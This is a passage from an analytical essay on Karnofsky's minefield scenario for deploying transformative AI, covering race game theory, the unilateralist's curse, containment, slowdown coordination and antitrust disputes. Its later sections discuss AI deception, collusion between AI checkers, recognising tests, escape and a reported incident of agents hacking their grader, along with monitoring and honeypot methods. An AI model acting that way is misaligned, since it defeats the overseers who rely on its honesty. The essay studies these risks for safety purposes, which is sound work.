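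His concern predates the Magma scenario. In the 2021 Cold Takes post, he contrasted a "caution" frame, which focuses on avoiding a disaster for everyone, with a "competition" frame, which focuses on who builds powerful AI first. He took both seriously but feared that people would overrate competition, because it lets them help the "good guys", whom they tend to identify too confidently, and because the work it favours is often exciting and lucrative. Another Cold Takes post describes someone who hears that AI will be powerful and rushes off to make sure that people they like build it first.

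Karnofsky has since reported feeling this kind of pressure himself. Under Anthropic's earlier policy, the company could have had to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed certain capability thresholds. He writes of "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its systems lacked those capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. As an employee, he isn't an independent judge of that, but his account of the pressure is more persuasive because it doesn't flatter the company.

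Williams and Freund point out that if a company is allowed to proceed because its rivals are dangerous, it also has an incentive to argue that it is adding little risk, even when it is adding a lot.

Tan gives a formula for the way a sincere concern for safety can add to the pressure. If a player thinks its own system is more likely to be aligned than its rival's, the advantage of going first increases by:

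D(π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls this the "saviour premium". The worse a catastrophe would be, the larger the premium, so the player most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to deploy. The reasoning is sound if that player is safer than its rivals. But two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, and at most one of them can be right.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a comparable decision in 1939. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how he realised that uranium fission might make an extraordinarily powerful bomb possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat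 and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

### The unilateralist's curse

Harmful deployment can also happen without any bias towards one's own company. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone, any one of whom can take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value, some too high and others too low, and acts if their estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore be taken if even one person overestimates its value enough to think it is beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

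In their model, the action's true value is V, and each of N people sees V plus an independent random error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that somebody takes a harmful action is:

1 − F(−V)ᴺ

Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. One person acting alone makes the mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50% in a group of four and about 82% in a group of ten. As the group grows, its average estimate tends to become more accurate, but the highest estimate, which decides what happens, tends to become worse. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

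If several companies can deploy powerful AI, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to deploy first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats this as a case of the unilateralist's curse and warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. It cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most were presumably far from the frontier, but in the model of the curse, four capable actors are enough to make the chance of a mistake 50%.

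Bostrom and colleagues' analysis applies imperfectly to AI. They assume that the action has the same value whoever takes it, but some companies' systems may be safer than others. They also assume that errors are independent, but AI companies use similar methods and read much of the same research, so they may well be wrong in the same direction. That would make the number of companies matter less, but also make their agreement less reassuring.

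Tan presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the curse, but the two have different causes. The premium comes from a player's belief that it is safer than its rival. The curse can arise even if all players consider themselves equally safe, because their estimates differ.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, though in AI some of that information might help careless developers. They can also demand a larger expected benefit before acting, in case theirs is the most optimistic estimate. In one version of the model, the best threshold rises from zero for a person acting alone to 0.54 for two people and 1 for four. Magma could similarly refuse to deploy when it expects only a small net benefit.

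Another remedy is to defer to a group decision or a trusted institution, which in the nearcast might be IAIA. But a vote among only those able to act may favour action, because people who thought the project was a bad idea may never have developed the ability to carry it out. This concern applies strongly to AI, since a poll of leading AI companies would leave out everyone who thought starting one was too dangerous.

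*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to treating the unilateralist's curse as a flaw that affects all agents, however they reason. Bostrom and colleagues had themselves shown that sufficiently rational people can correct for it without communicating. That offers little reassurance here, because Magma's rivals would have to make the correction too.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases a historical objection on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much progress has come from people who defied their contemporaries. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought it wrong. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons.

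The historical record is also a poor guide to an action that could disempower humanity. In 1859, the grazier Thomas Austin released a few rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Societies can recover from mistakes of that size and still benefit overall if enough other unilateral actions succeed, but they might not recover from a single misaligned AI takeover.

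### Where the example is too simple

The worked example treats the danger from Magma's system as independent of the danger from its rival's, but if alignment is very hard, both are probably dangerous. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard, which makes a₀, a₁ and b twice the values given above, or easy, which makes them all zero. The averages are unchanged, and the break-even point moves only from 33% to about 36%. This kind of correlation barely affects the decision, but it gives Magma a reason to find out whether alignment is hard, since evidence that it is easy would make further delay pointless.

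The example also leaves out misuse. People could use a perfectly aligned system to build weapons or seize power, and *Against racing to AGI* emphasises that solving alignment would not remove such dangers. These dangers could arise long after the first deployment. If Magma's system made misuse more likely, the case for deploying early would be weaker, though a delay would help only if Magma or governments used it to prepare.

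Besides adding inaction risk, waiting delays the benefits of deployment. A system that can cure diseases will save fewer lives if it arrives a year later. If the developer counts those benefits, reducing the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 19% may no longer justify a long delay. That depends on how much worse one thinks a permanent loss of human control would be than a year of preventable deaths.

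Finally, Magma can deploy the system in part. It might give the system only to its own safety researchers, or allow it to do a narrow set of tasks under close supervision. This could make the next version safer sooner while exposing the world to less risk from the current one. However, Karnofsky notes that confining models to very limited settings can slow a company almost as much as a pause. Partial deployment also carries some action risk, because a misaligned system inside Magma might still escape.

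## What does the picture of racing through a minefield add?

Karnofsky compares the deployment problem to a race through a minefield. Everyone wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too fast may set off a mine, and a single mine is big enough to endanger all the racers. Ted Sanders, who read a draft, suggested this analogy in place of an older one about removing the mines.

The minefield picture presents Magma's rivals as people making their own choices, some of whom may be as worried as Magma is. Magma can therefore ask what the careful developers could do together, whereas comparing action risk with inaction risk treats rivals as a hazard to estimate.

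The analogy also depends on the mines being hard to see. If everyone could tell which AI systems were dangerous, even a selfish company would avoid deploying one that might destroy it.

### Containment and the limits on speed

Karnofsky divides companies, governments and other influential actors into cautious ones, who take the risk of misaligned AI very seriously, and incautious ones, who don't. He hopes that at any given time the cautious actors will together be able to *contain* the incautious ones, either by stopping them from deploying misaligned AI or by stopping such AI from causing a catastrophe.

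In one respect this requires less than winning the race, because no single careful company has to come first, and the world could survive a careless deployment if everyone else's defences held. But the condition has to hold all the time, since one lapse could cause a catastrophe.

Containment requires cautious actors to move fast enough that other people's AI can't overpower them, but slowly enough that they don't cause a disaster themselves. The minimum speed depends on how fast incautious actors are moving and how much safe AI it takes to hold off a given amount of dangerous AI, while the maximum depends on how quickly cautious actors learn to make their own systems safe.

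There may be no speed that satisfies both limits. If careless developers move quickly and alignment research is slow, cautious actors will be in danger at any speed unless they can change the limits.

Karnofsky lists six kinds of action that could help: alignment research, threat assessment (measuring and demonstrating the danger), avoiding races, selective information sharing, global monitoring and defensive deployment. Alignment research raises the upper limit, while monitoring reduces the lower limit by slowing dangerous projects. Threat assessment can have either effect, since evidence of danger may make a careless actor more cautious, and evidence of safety lets everyone go faster.

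Karnofsky thinks it would be a mistake for cautious actors to give up AI development entirely. Incautious actors would then probably have the more powerful systems, and he expects containment to require powerful AI. This argument is strongest when companies have to protect themselves. A government might be able to stop a dangerous project without better AI, and Karnofsky mentions sanctions, cyberwarfare and military attacks as possible methods.

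### Companies A and B

Some races could happen even if every participant were cautious. In Karnofsky's example, Company A is close to building very powerful AI and would love to go slowly, but it fears that Company B will be less careful and get there first. B might then endanger the world or, if its AI turns out to be safe, beat A commercially. B has the same fear about A, so both race, although each would slow down if it could count on the other to do the same.

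Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. A does best to race if B races and to hold back if B holds back, so either pattern can be stable. Companies in this position mainly need good reason to believe each other. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would do better by racing whatever B did, so an agreement would also need penalties or some other way to change the incentives.

Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, shows how the level of danger can turn one game into the other. Two players choose whether to build a powerful technology. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. So far this is an ordinary arms race, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then adds a chance that building destroys everything, which costs each player 10 units. If that chance is 50%, the expected payoffs are:

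| | B builds | B does not build |
|---|---|---|
| A builds | A: −6, B: −6 | A: −1, B: −10 |
| A does not build | A: −10, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so this is an assurance game. To see where it changes, let p be the chance of destruction:

- If B doesn't build, A gets 9 − 20p from building and 0 from not building. Building is better when p is below 45%.
- If B builds, A gets −1 − 10p from building and −10 from not building. Building is better when p is below 90%.

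Below 45%, the players are in a prisoner's dilemma. Between 45% and 90%, they are in an assurance game, and above 90%, neither should build, regardless of what the other does. Grace made up the payoffs, so these percentages are not estimates for AI. But other payoffs of this kind give the same order, and Fudenberg and Koh find a similar order in their model of profit-seeking firms.

The game also depends on how much each side minds the other winning. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith imagines two countries that could build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). One country thinks the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a strong reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50% by the country's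 own estimate.

Suppose this country values extinction at 0, survival under its own leadership at 1, and survival under its rival's leadership at u. If both go slowly, survival is worth the average of 1 and u, and mutual restraint has an expected value of 0.45(1 + u). Rushing alone has an expected value of 0.5, so restraint is better if u is above about 0.11. With these numbers, the country faces a prisoner's dilemma only if it considers a world led by its rival little better than extinction.

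If going slowly reduced the risk only to 40%, u would have to be above about 0.67. A moderate dislike of the rival would then turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Companies that want others to slow down therefore need to show that they could use the extra time to make AI much safer.

Some actors fit neither game. Carlsmith notes that someone who doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and may not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Karnofsky now thinks many AI developers are like this. In his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he rejected the idea that the AI race is mainly a coordination problem. He expected progress to slow only slightly if everyone who shared his concerns stayed away from AI companies.

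That limits what the example of A and B can explain. Even if the two companies made a deal, they would still have to contain a Company C that saw no reason to join.

Some recent evidence suggests that AI companies are in A's position. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, which counts somewhat against Karnofsky's view, though asking for tools to slow down is a smaller commitment than slowing down.

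That month, the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the labs as being in the other game, the prisoner's dilemma. But Anthropic's stated position is closer to Company A's. In a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

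Such statements don't show which game the companies are in. A company that intended to keep racing could say the same thing, hoping its rivals would slow down. Verification would help expose such a bluff and help sincere companies trust each other.

Writers on rivalry between countries disagree in a similar way. *Against racing to AGI* presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and argues against it. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Katzke and Futerman consider the race a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game.

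For companies, Karnofsky suggests deals ranging from sharing safety research to a merger, and warns that they would need careful design to avoid breaking antitrust law. One reader of his post suggested that leading AI companies could hold shares in each other, as some carmakers do, so that each would lose less if another won.

### If safety costs only 10% more

Suppose making a powerful AI safe took about 10% more effort than building a dangerous one. Karnofsky thinks the situation would still be "pretty nerve-wracking", because many developers might build systems without the extra effort.

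Even safety measures that take little effort may not be enough when many people can build powerful AI. For illustration, if ten developers each independently had a 90% chance of making that effort, the chance that all ten did so would be only about 35%.

A developer might skip the extra work without knowing it is needed, because its AI already behaves well enough to sell. Or a company in a close race might know about the risk and still prefer to keep its lead. Karnofsky adds that shareholders could sue a standard corporation for holding back a dangerous but profitable system.

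A developer could estimate the danger correctly and still not care enough to spend the 10%. This differs from the unilateralist's curse, in which well-meaning people act because they overestimate the benefits.

Containment makes the problem less severe, since nine careful developers might be able to stop the tenth from causing a catastrophe. They could also reduce the "safety tax", the money or speed a company gives up to make AI safer. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky argued that a company could get very large safety benefits from a very small safety tax, and that other companies would then be more likely to copy it. But a developer that sees no danger may not accept even a 1% tax unless customers, employees or governments insist.

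### A model in which everyone understands the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which every team knows that cutting safety increases the risk of disaster. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to μ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the winner's precautions determine the risk for everyone.

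A team has a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means capability matters much more than cutting corners.

The model assumes that the teams' safety levels are in equilibrium. In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of letting another team win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it now has an extra risk ε of causing a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

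s = μ / (en)

If the result is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity means less safety. With many teams, each has only a small chance of winning, so it has less reason to worry about the consequences of winning.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses:

s = x / (en − e + 1)

If all the teams know everyone's capabilities, the leader's choice depends on Δ, its lead over the second team. The second team can win only by reducing its safety to s − Δ. Its expected payoff from doing so is s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it lets the leader win. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level at which its rival has no reason to overtake it:

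s = Δ / e

Both formulas are again capped at 1. This last version is closest to Magma's situation. The leader can use its lead to improve safety, and it gets more safety from the same lead when its rival is friendlier. Carlsmith calls using a lead this way "burning a lead".

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give the following chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
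|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and having fewer teams usually does. But when teams know only their own capabilities and capability matters a lot, having more teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a larger group is less likely to have a weak winner. With μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from about 1.3% to 0.5%.

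The more surprising result is that teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. However, when capability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

This seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh, who find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The difference is that teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to each other over time. More openness therefore looks useful when companies are trying to keep an agreement, but could make things worse when they are simply racing.

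Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams and building trust between them, much as Karnofsky does for Companies A and B. But their model leaves out containment, because the race ends with the first AI and a careful winner never has to deal with a careless team that finishes later. Every team in the model also understands the risk, so none is incautious in Karnofsky's sense. Competition alone can therefore make a race dangerous, and adding teams that deny the danger would probably make it worse.

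### Everyone may think they are the careful one

In a comment on one of Karnofsky's later posts, a reader worried that every AI company would think it could be the successful, careful one, which would give all of them another justification for making AI more capable. The reader also asked whether a company would have tests for deciding when to pause and work on safety, or would just "know it when they see it."

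Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He said people who think constantly about the risks should, in theory, be able to decide reasonably when to pause. In practice, he thought there was a lot of important work to do beforehand to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards.

That reply accepts most of the objection. The idea of containment could make the problem worse, because a company that wrongly considers itself cautious will count its own AI as part of the world's defences. It can also defend almost any speed by saying it has to stay ahead of incautious developers. Karnofsky later acknowledged that until AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten humanity, a company can nearly always argue that it should move fast now to stay relevant and do good later. He knew of no failsafe way to decide whether to trust a company's leaders.

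A company could set its conditions for pausing in advance and let outsiders check whether it has met them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Such evaluators could challenge a company's view of itself, but they couldn't make it pause without some power over its decisions.

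### Could developers slow down instead?

Grace published her essay on 22 December 2022, the same day as Karnofsky's minefield post. She argues that people worried about AI have dismissed slowing it down too quickly. She isn't certain that any particular attempt would be a good idea, but thinks the first guess should be that it probably would be.

Grace argues that societies often hold back valuable technologies for safety or ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued human cloning, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. Progress can also be slow for more ordinary reasons. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes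 that the economic forces behind new technology are weaker than people tend to think.

She also thinks people imagine coordination too narrowly, as a global treaty that everyone is tempted to break. People can all avoid something without a treaty if they don't want to do it, which is why almost nobody eats sand. If building a certain kind of AI would probably kill its builders, good information about the danger might be enough to stop most of them. Social disapproval and similar laws in different countries could discourage many of the rest.

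This challenges Karnofsky's reason for rejecting full abstention, which assumes that incautious actors would carry on. Grace expects some of them to change their minds. She also argues that a company can reduce the risk from a determined rival without racing it. In one of her models, a rival puts all its effort into speed, and any safety work you do is half as useful to the rival as to you. Unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. Your best choice is still to invest fully in safety, which reduces your chance of winning from 50% to zero but gets the rival halfway to full safety.

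That result depends on the rival using the research. A rival that ignores it would be as dangerous as before, and incautious developers are the most likely to ignore it. Grace says her models have many flaws and that their results change with the numbers used. The models show that racing isn't obviously right, but not that a company like Magma should give up its lead.

Her historical examples also have a limit. Carl Shulman pointed out to Karnofsky that opposition to nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut their use by more than half, but the countries that kept using them didn't quickly take over the world's energy or food production. AI is growing much faster. If effective computing power for AI quadruples each year, a developer with one-sixteenth of the leader's resources can match the leader's current level in two years. Restrictions that leave a few developers free to continue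 may therefore delay AI only briefly.

Shulman still thought a few extra months could be valuable, and Grace argues that even a year or two would allow more safety research and give public opinion time to change. Karnofsky would also like AI progress to be slower. He and Grace disagree mainly about whether careful companies should keep building powerful AI while they try to slow it down. His view that they should looks right for a company whose rivals would replace it, but is less convincing if governments can slow those rivals down.

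Grace guessed that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would be enough to get "a decent slow-down". In September 2026, ABC News reported that Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk and others had said AI development needed to slow. It described competition, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles, and said the companies' proposals depended on the companies cooperating with each other and, to some extent, on government regulation.

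## What should the developer do with its lead before it has a system it trusts?

Karnofsky divides the scenario into three phases. In Phase 1, Magma is close to transformative AI, or already has it but can't be confident that it is aligned. Phase 2 begins when Magma has a system that is both transformative and reliably aligned, while careless developers elsewhere are still a danger. Phase 3 begins when misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere.

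Magma's main job in Phase 1 is to make its own systems safer, so that it reaches Phase 2 before its lead runs out. Karnofsky also wants it to guard against theft, make deals with rivals, and produce evidence and methods that other developers can use, while IAIA monitors everyone. He doesn't say how Magma should divide its effort among these jobs, because he thinks that depends too much on the situation.

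### Making its own systems safer

Magma first needs more accurate feedback, so that training doesn't reward deception. Other AI systems can help the human judges catch problems such as a program that secretly tampers with its test environment to make its results look better. If research into the inner workings of neural networks advances enough, the judges could also check how the AI reached its answer.

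Even accurate feedback covers only the situations that come up in training, which may include few chances to take control from people. Karnofsky therefore wants Magma to use adversarial training, which means searching for unusual inputs, including fake opportunities to seize power, and penalising any bad behaviour they provoke. If this works extremely well, the AI will never be confident that an opportunity is real, but if it works badly, the AI may just get better at recognising tests.

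Magma also has to measure the danger that remains. It could re-examine AI-written code that has passed the usual checks, using a hundred times the normal effort, or review work from early in training with newer tools. Karnofsky also suggests giving a system a virtual environment that it could take over. Magma would commit to spending $10 million on running the environment, and to then shutting down both it and the system, whatever the system did. A misaligned system could use those resources now, or behave well and hope that some future AI would reward it. Karnofsky hopes it would take the resources and so reveal its misalignment. Lifland doubts that a very advanced system would be fooled by this.

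Karnofsky thinks that if an audit finds a problem, Magma should usually conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn other developers, rather than penalise the behaviour and move on.

His plan relies heavily on AI systems that check one another. An AI that looks for lies in another AI's work doesn't have to be cleverer than people in every way. If it thinks like the system it is checking, it may spot tricks that people would miss. But when two systems disagree, people may be unable to tell which is right. The systems might also collude, with one hiding another's deception in return for a later favour.

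Magma can make collusion harder by giving its systems different abilities and incentives. Lifland and Siegmann also suggest limiting how the systems communicate and dividing a fixed reward among them based on how many flaws each finds, so that one system's gain is another's loss.

Lifland and Siegmann disagree with Karnofsky about how reliably supervisors must catch deception. Karnofsky argues that even a small increase in the chance of catching it could make deception much less rewarding, partly because Magma can punish hard-to-detect deception more severely. Lifland and Siegmann reply that supervisors may think they catch half of all deceptive actions when they catch 5%, and that severe penalties also fall on honest work that supervisors mistake for deception.

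A simple calculation shows the problem. Suppose the AI gets a reward of 1 for an action that supervisors approve, loses P for one that they flag, and gets 0 for doing nothing. Let d be the chance that supervisors flag a deceptive action and f the chance that they wrongly flag an honest one. The expected rewards are:

- Deceptive action: (1 − d) − dP
- Honest action: (1 − f) − fP

Deception has a negative expected reward when d is above 1/(1 + P), and honest work has a positive one only when f is below 1/(1 + P). If supervisors catch half of all deception, a penalty slightly above 1 is enough. If they catch 5%, the penalty has to be above 19, and they have to wrongly flag fewer than one in twenty honest actions. A low chance of detection can therefore deter deception without deterring honest work, but only if false alarms are even rarer. The calculation also assumes that the AI cares about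 its reward, which Lifland and Siegmann don't take for granted.

### Why this takes longer than making a product

A product can sell well if it behaves properly in nearly all the situations customers put it in. But the failure Karnofsky fears might happen only once, when a system first detects a real opportunity to gain power, and ordinary commercial testing might never produce that situation. He also thinks Magma's prospects are much better if its systems pass the key safety tests on the first try, because a system that passes only after retraining may have learned to recognise the tests.

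A company that does only what its product needs may also spend little on security, because its systems can't yet threaten humanity. Karnofsky imagines one of those systems escaping. It can't do much harm by itself, but it creates security holes that a later, more capable system can use.

Six to 24 months might be enough to do better. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He says slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, and compares studying them then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more informative.

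Lifland (2026) is less hopeful. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he argues that developers are more than a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Magma needs to align only its first transformative systems during its lead, which may be easier. But if even that takes many years, no amount of safety work inside the company will be enough, and Magma will need to find ways to lengthen its lead.

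### Keeping the system in and thieves out

Good security lowers action risk by making it harder for Magma's own untrusted AI to escape. It also lowers inaction risk by protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Someone who stole the weights could deploy the model with little further work and might neglect safety.

Karnofsky thinks AI companies should probably have been building extremely strong security in 2022, including teams that attack the company's own defences to find weaknesses. He expects Magma to need more help from AI as AI gets better at finding security holes. This is a problem in Phase 1 because Magma doesn't yet trust its best systems, which could leave some holes open for themselves if they are misaligned. Magma could use weaker systems that it trusts more, but they might miss holes that a stronger system would find.

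The danger from a developer's own AI systems is no longer hypothetical. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the "grader" evaluating them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic.

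### Deals with rivals

Karnofsky thinks deals with rivals, besides easing the pressure to race, could let the companies collaborate more freely and keep a larger lead over everyone else. This mainly lowers inaction risk, but can also lower action risk if Magma uses the extra time well.

He thinks deals could become easier once Magma is clearly likely to reach transformative AI first. In 2022, his impression was that companies had radically different views about which of them would matter most, and such companies will also disagree about what share of a joint project each deserves. But waiting for a clear leader could leave too little time for a deal, since negotiating a merger could take many months and Magma may have only six.

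Deals also don't bind anyone who refuses to join, and an agreement to hold back products can break antitrust law even if safety is the reason.

That legal problem became a public dispute in September 2026. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), Amodei wrote that it would help if the US government mediated talks between AI companies "or at least" enabled them. The government wouldn't have to take part, but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start work.

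Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports for the Associated Press that the plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. They claim the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions. They say the companies made this agreement mostly on 12 September, when the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with Amodei's proposals. They also point to the July statement in which AI company employees asked for help slowing automated AI research.

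Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's remarks about a waiver.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they treat a public exchange of promises to slow down as evidence of an illegal agreement. Two companies that would each slow down only if the other did need some way to reassure each other, and such an exchange is an obvious one. Even if the plaintiffs lose, the threat of similar lawsuits could make companies more reluctant to talk.

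According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", implying that they want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

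The critics have a point, because an agreement that slows everyone down can also protect whoever is ahead. Karnofsky's scenario avoids this problem by assuming that Magma is a good actor. Regulators can't assume that, so they would need to check that developers used the delay for safety work and that new competitors could still enter the market.

An antitrust waiver might also not be enough, or might not be necessary. Constantin (2026) writes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wants a US waiver, but that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes, with different degrees of legal protection and oversight, already give companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing test results is probably much easier to defend than agreeing to delay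 a product.

### Evidence and methods that anyone can use

Karnofsky also wants Magma to produce "public goods", which help developers everywhere understand and reduce the risk. Magma might demonstrate that its AI exploits security holes or manipulates its supervisors, publish training methods that make such behaviour less common, or offer briefings and training courses. A demonstration could also be reassuring if experts expected a model to exploit a hole and it didn't.

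Sharing evidence and methods lowers inaction risk if careless developers respond to the evidence or adopt the methods. Magma is well placed to help because it has the most advanced systems and may see a problem months before anyone else.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls asking people who joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice to explain this to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done so, he says, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it is plausible that safer practices spread this way, since AI companies compete hard for researchers. It works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about. Amodei also admits that while a leading company has more of this influence, being ahead speeds up the whole field.

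Magma's evidence could have the same side effect. A demonstration that an AI can break into a well-defended computer shows that the AI is powerful as well as dangerous, and some people will respond by investing in a competitor. A method that makes AI more obedient could also help a careless company sell its product sooner, without making it safe enough to prevent a takeover.

### Deciding what to share, and with whom

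Karnofsky proposes that Magma share information selectively, rather than publish everything it learns or keep it all secret. Magma would freely share what mainly makes AI safer, such as where misalignment tends to arise, and be much more careful with anything that helps others build powerful AI. The clearest example of something to protect is the weights of a powerful, unaligned model.

Much information would be both helpful and risky to share. Knowledge of how to avoid misaligned AI will often overlap with knowledge of how to build powerful AI, and evidence about the size of the risk will often reveal how fast AI is improving. Karnofsky suggests deciding case by case, and sometimes sharing such information with cautious companies without making it public. To do this, Magma would need legal arrangements for sharing secrets with competitors and internal rules against publicizing exciting new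 capabilities.

He leaves open how Magma should decide which companies count as cautious. A rival has a reason to appear cautious if it will get valuable research in return, and Magma has a reason to decide that its strongest competitors aren't cautious enough. A neutral body such as IAIA might judge this better than Magma. Secrets also become harder to protect as more companies learn them.

Anthropic and OpenAI made a decision of this kind in December 2026. They announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and worked closely with it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and withheld their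 methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. But they did tell everyone to move to newer encryption standards that don't have these weaknesses.

The companies gave defenders something useful while giving attackers relatively little, which is what Karnofsky had in mind. They still revealed that there was something to find, and according to the statement, American companies aren't the only ones doing such research. Secrecy may therefore only delay its discovery by others. That delay is still valuable because the two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027.

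Misaligned AI would be a harder case. The replacement for the weak cryptography already existed, so the companies could recommend it without explaining the attack. If Magma found a new way that training can make AI deceptive, it might have no fix to recommend, and other developers might need the details to find one.

### What IAIA would do

Ideally, IAIA would know how close every major AI project was to dangerous capabilities and what safety measures it was taking. This could lower inaction risk directly, by helping IAIA stop dangerous projects, and indirectly, by informing Magma's decisions. Magma's decision about whether to wait depends heavily on how soon a rival will deploy, and IAIA could estimate this far better than Magma could. IAIA would also check Magma itself, which could lower action risk if Magma had become too confident in its own system.

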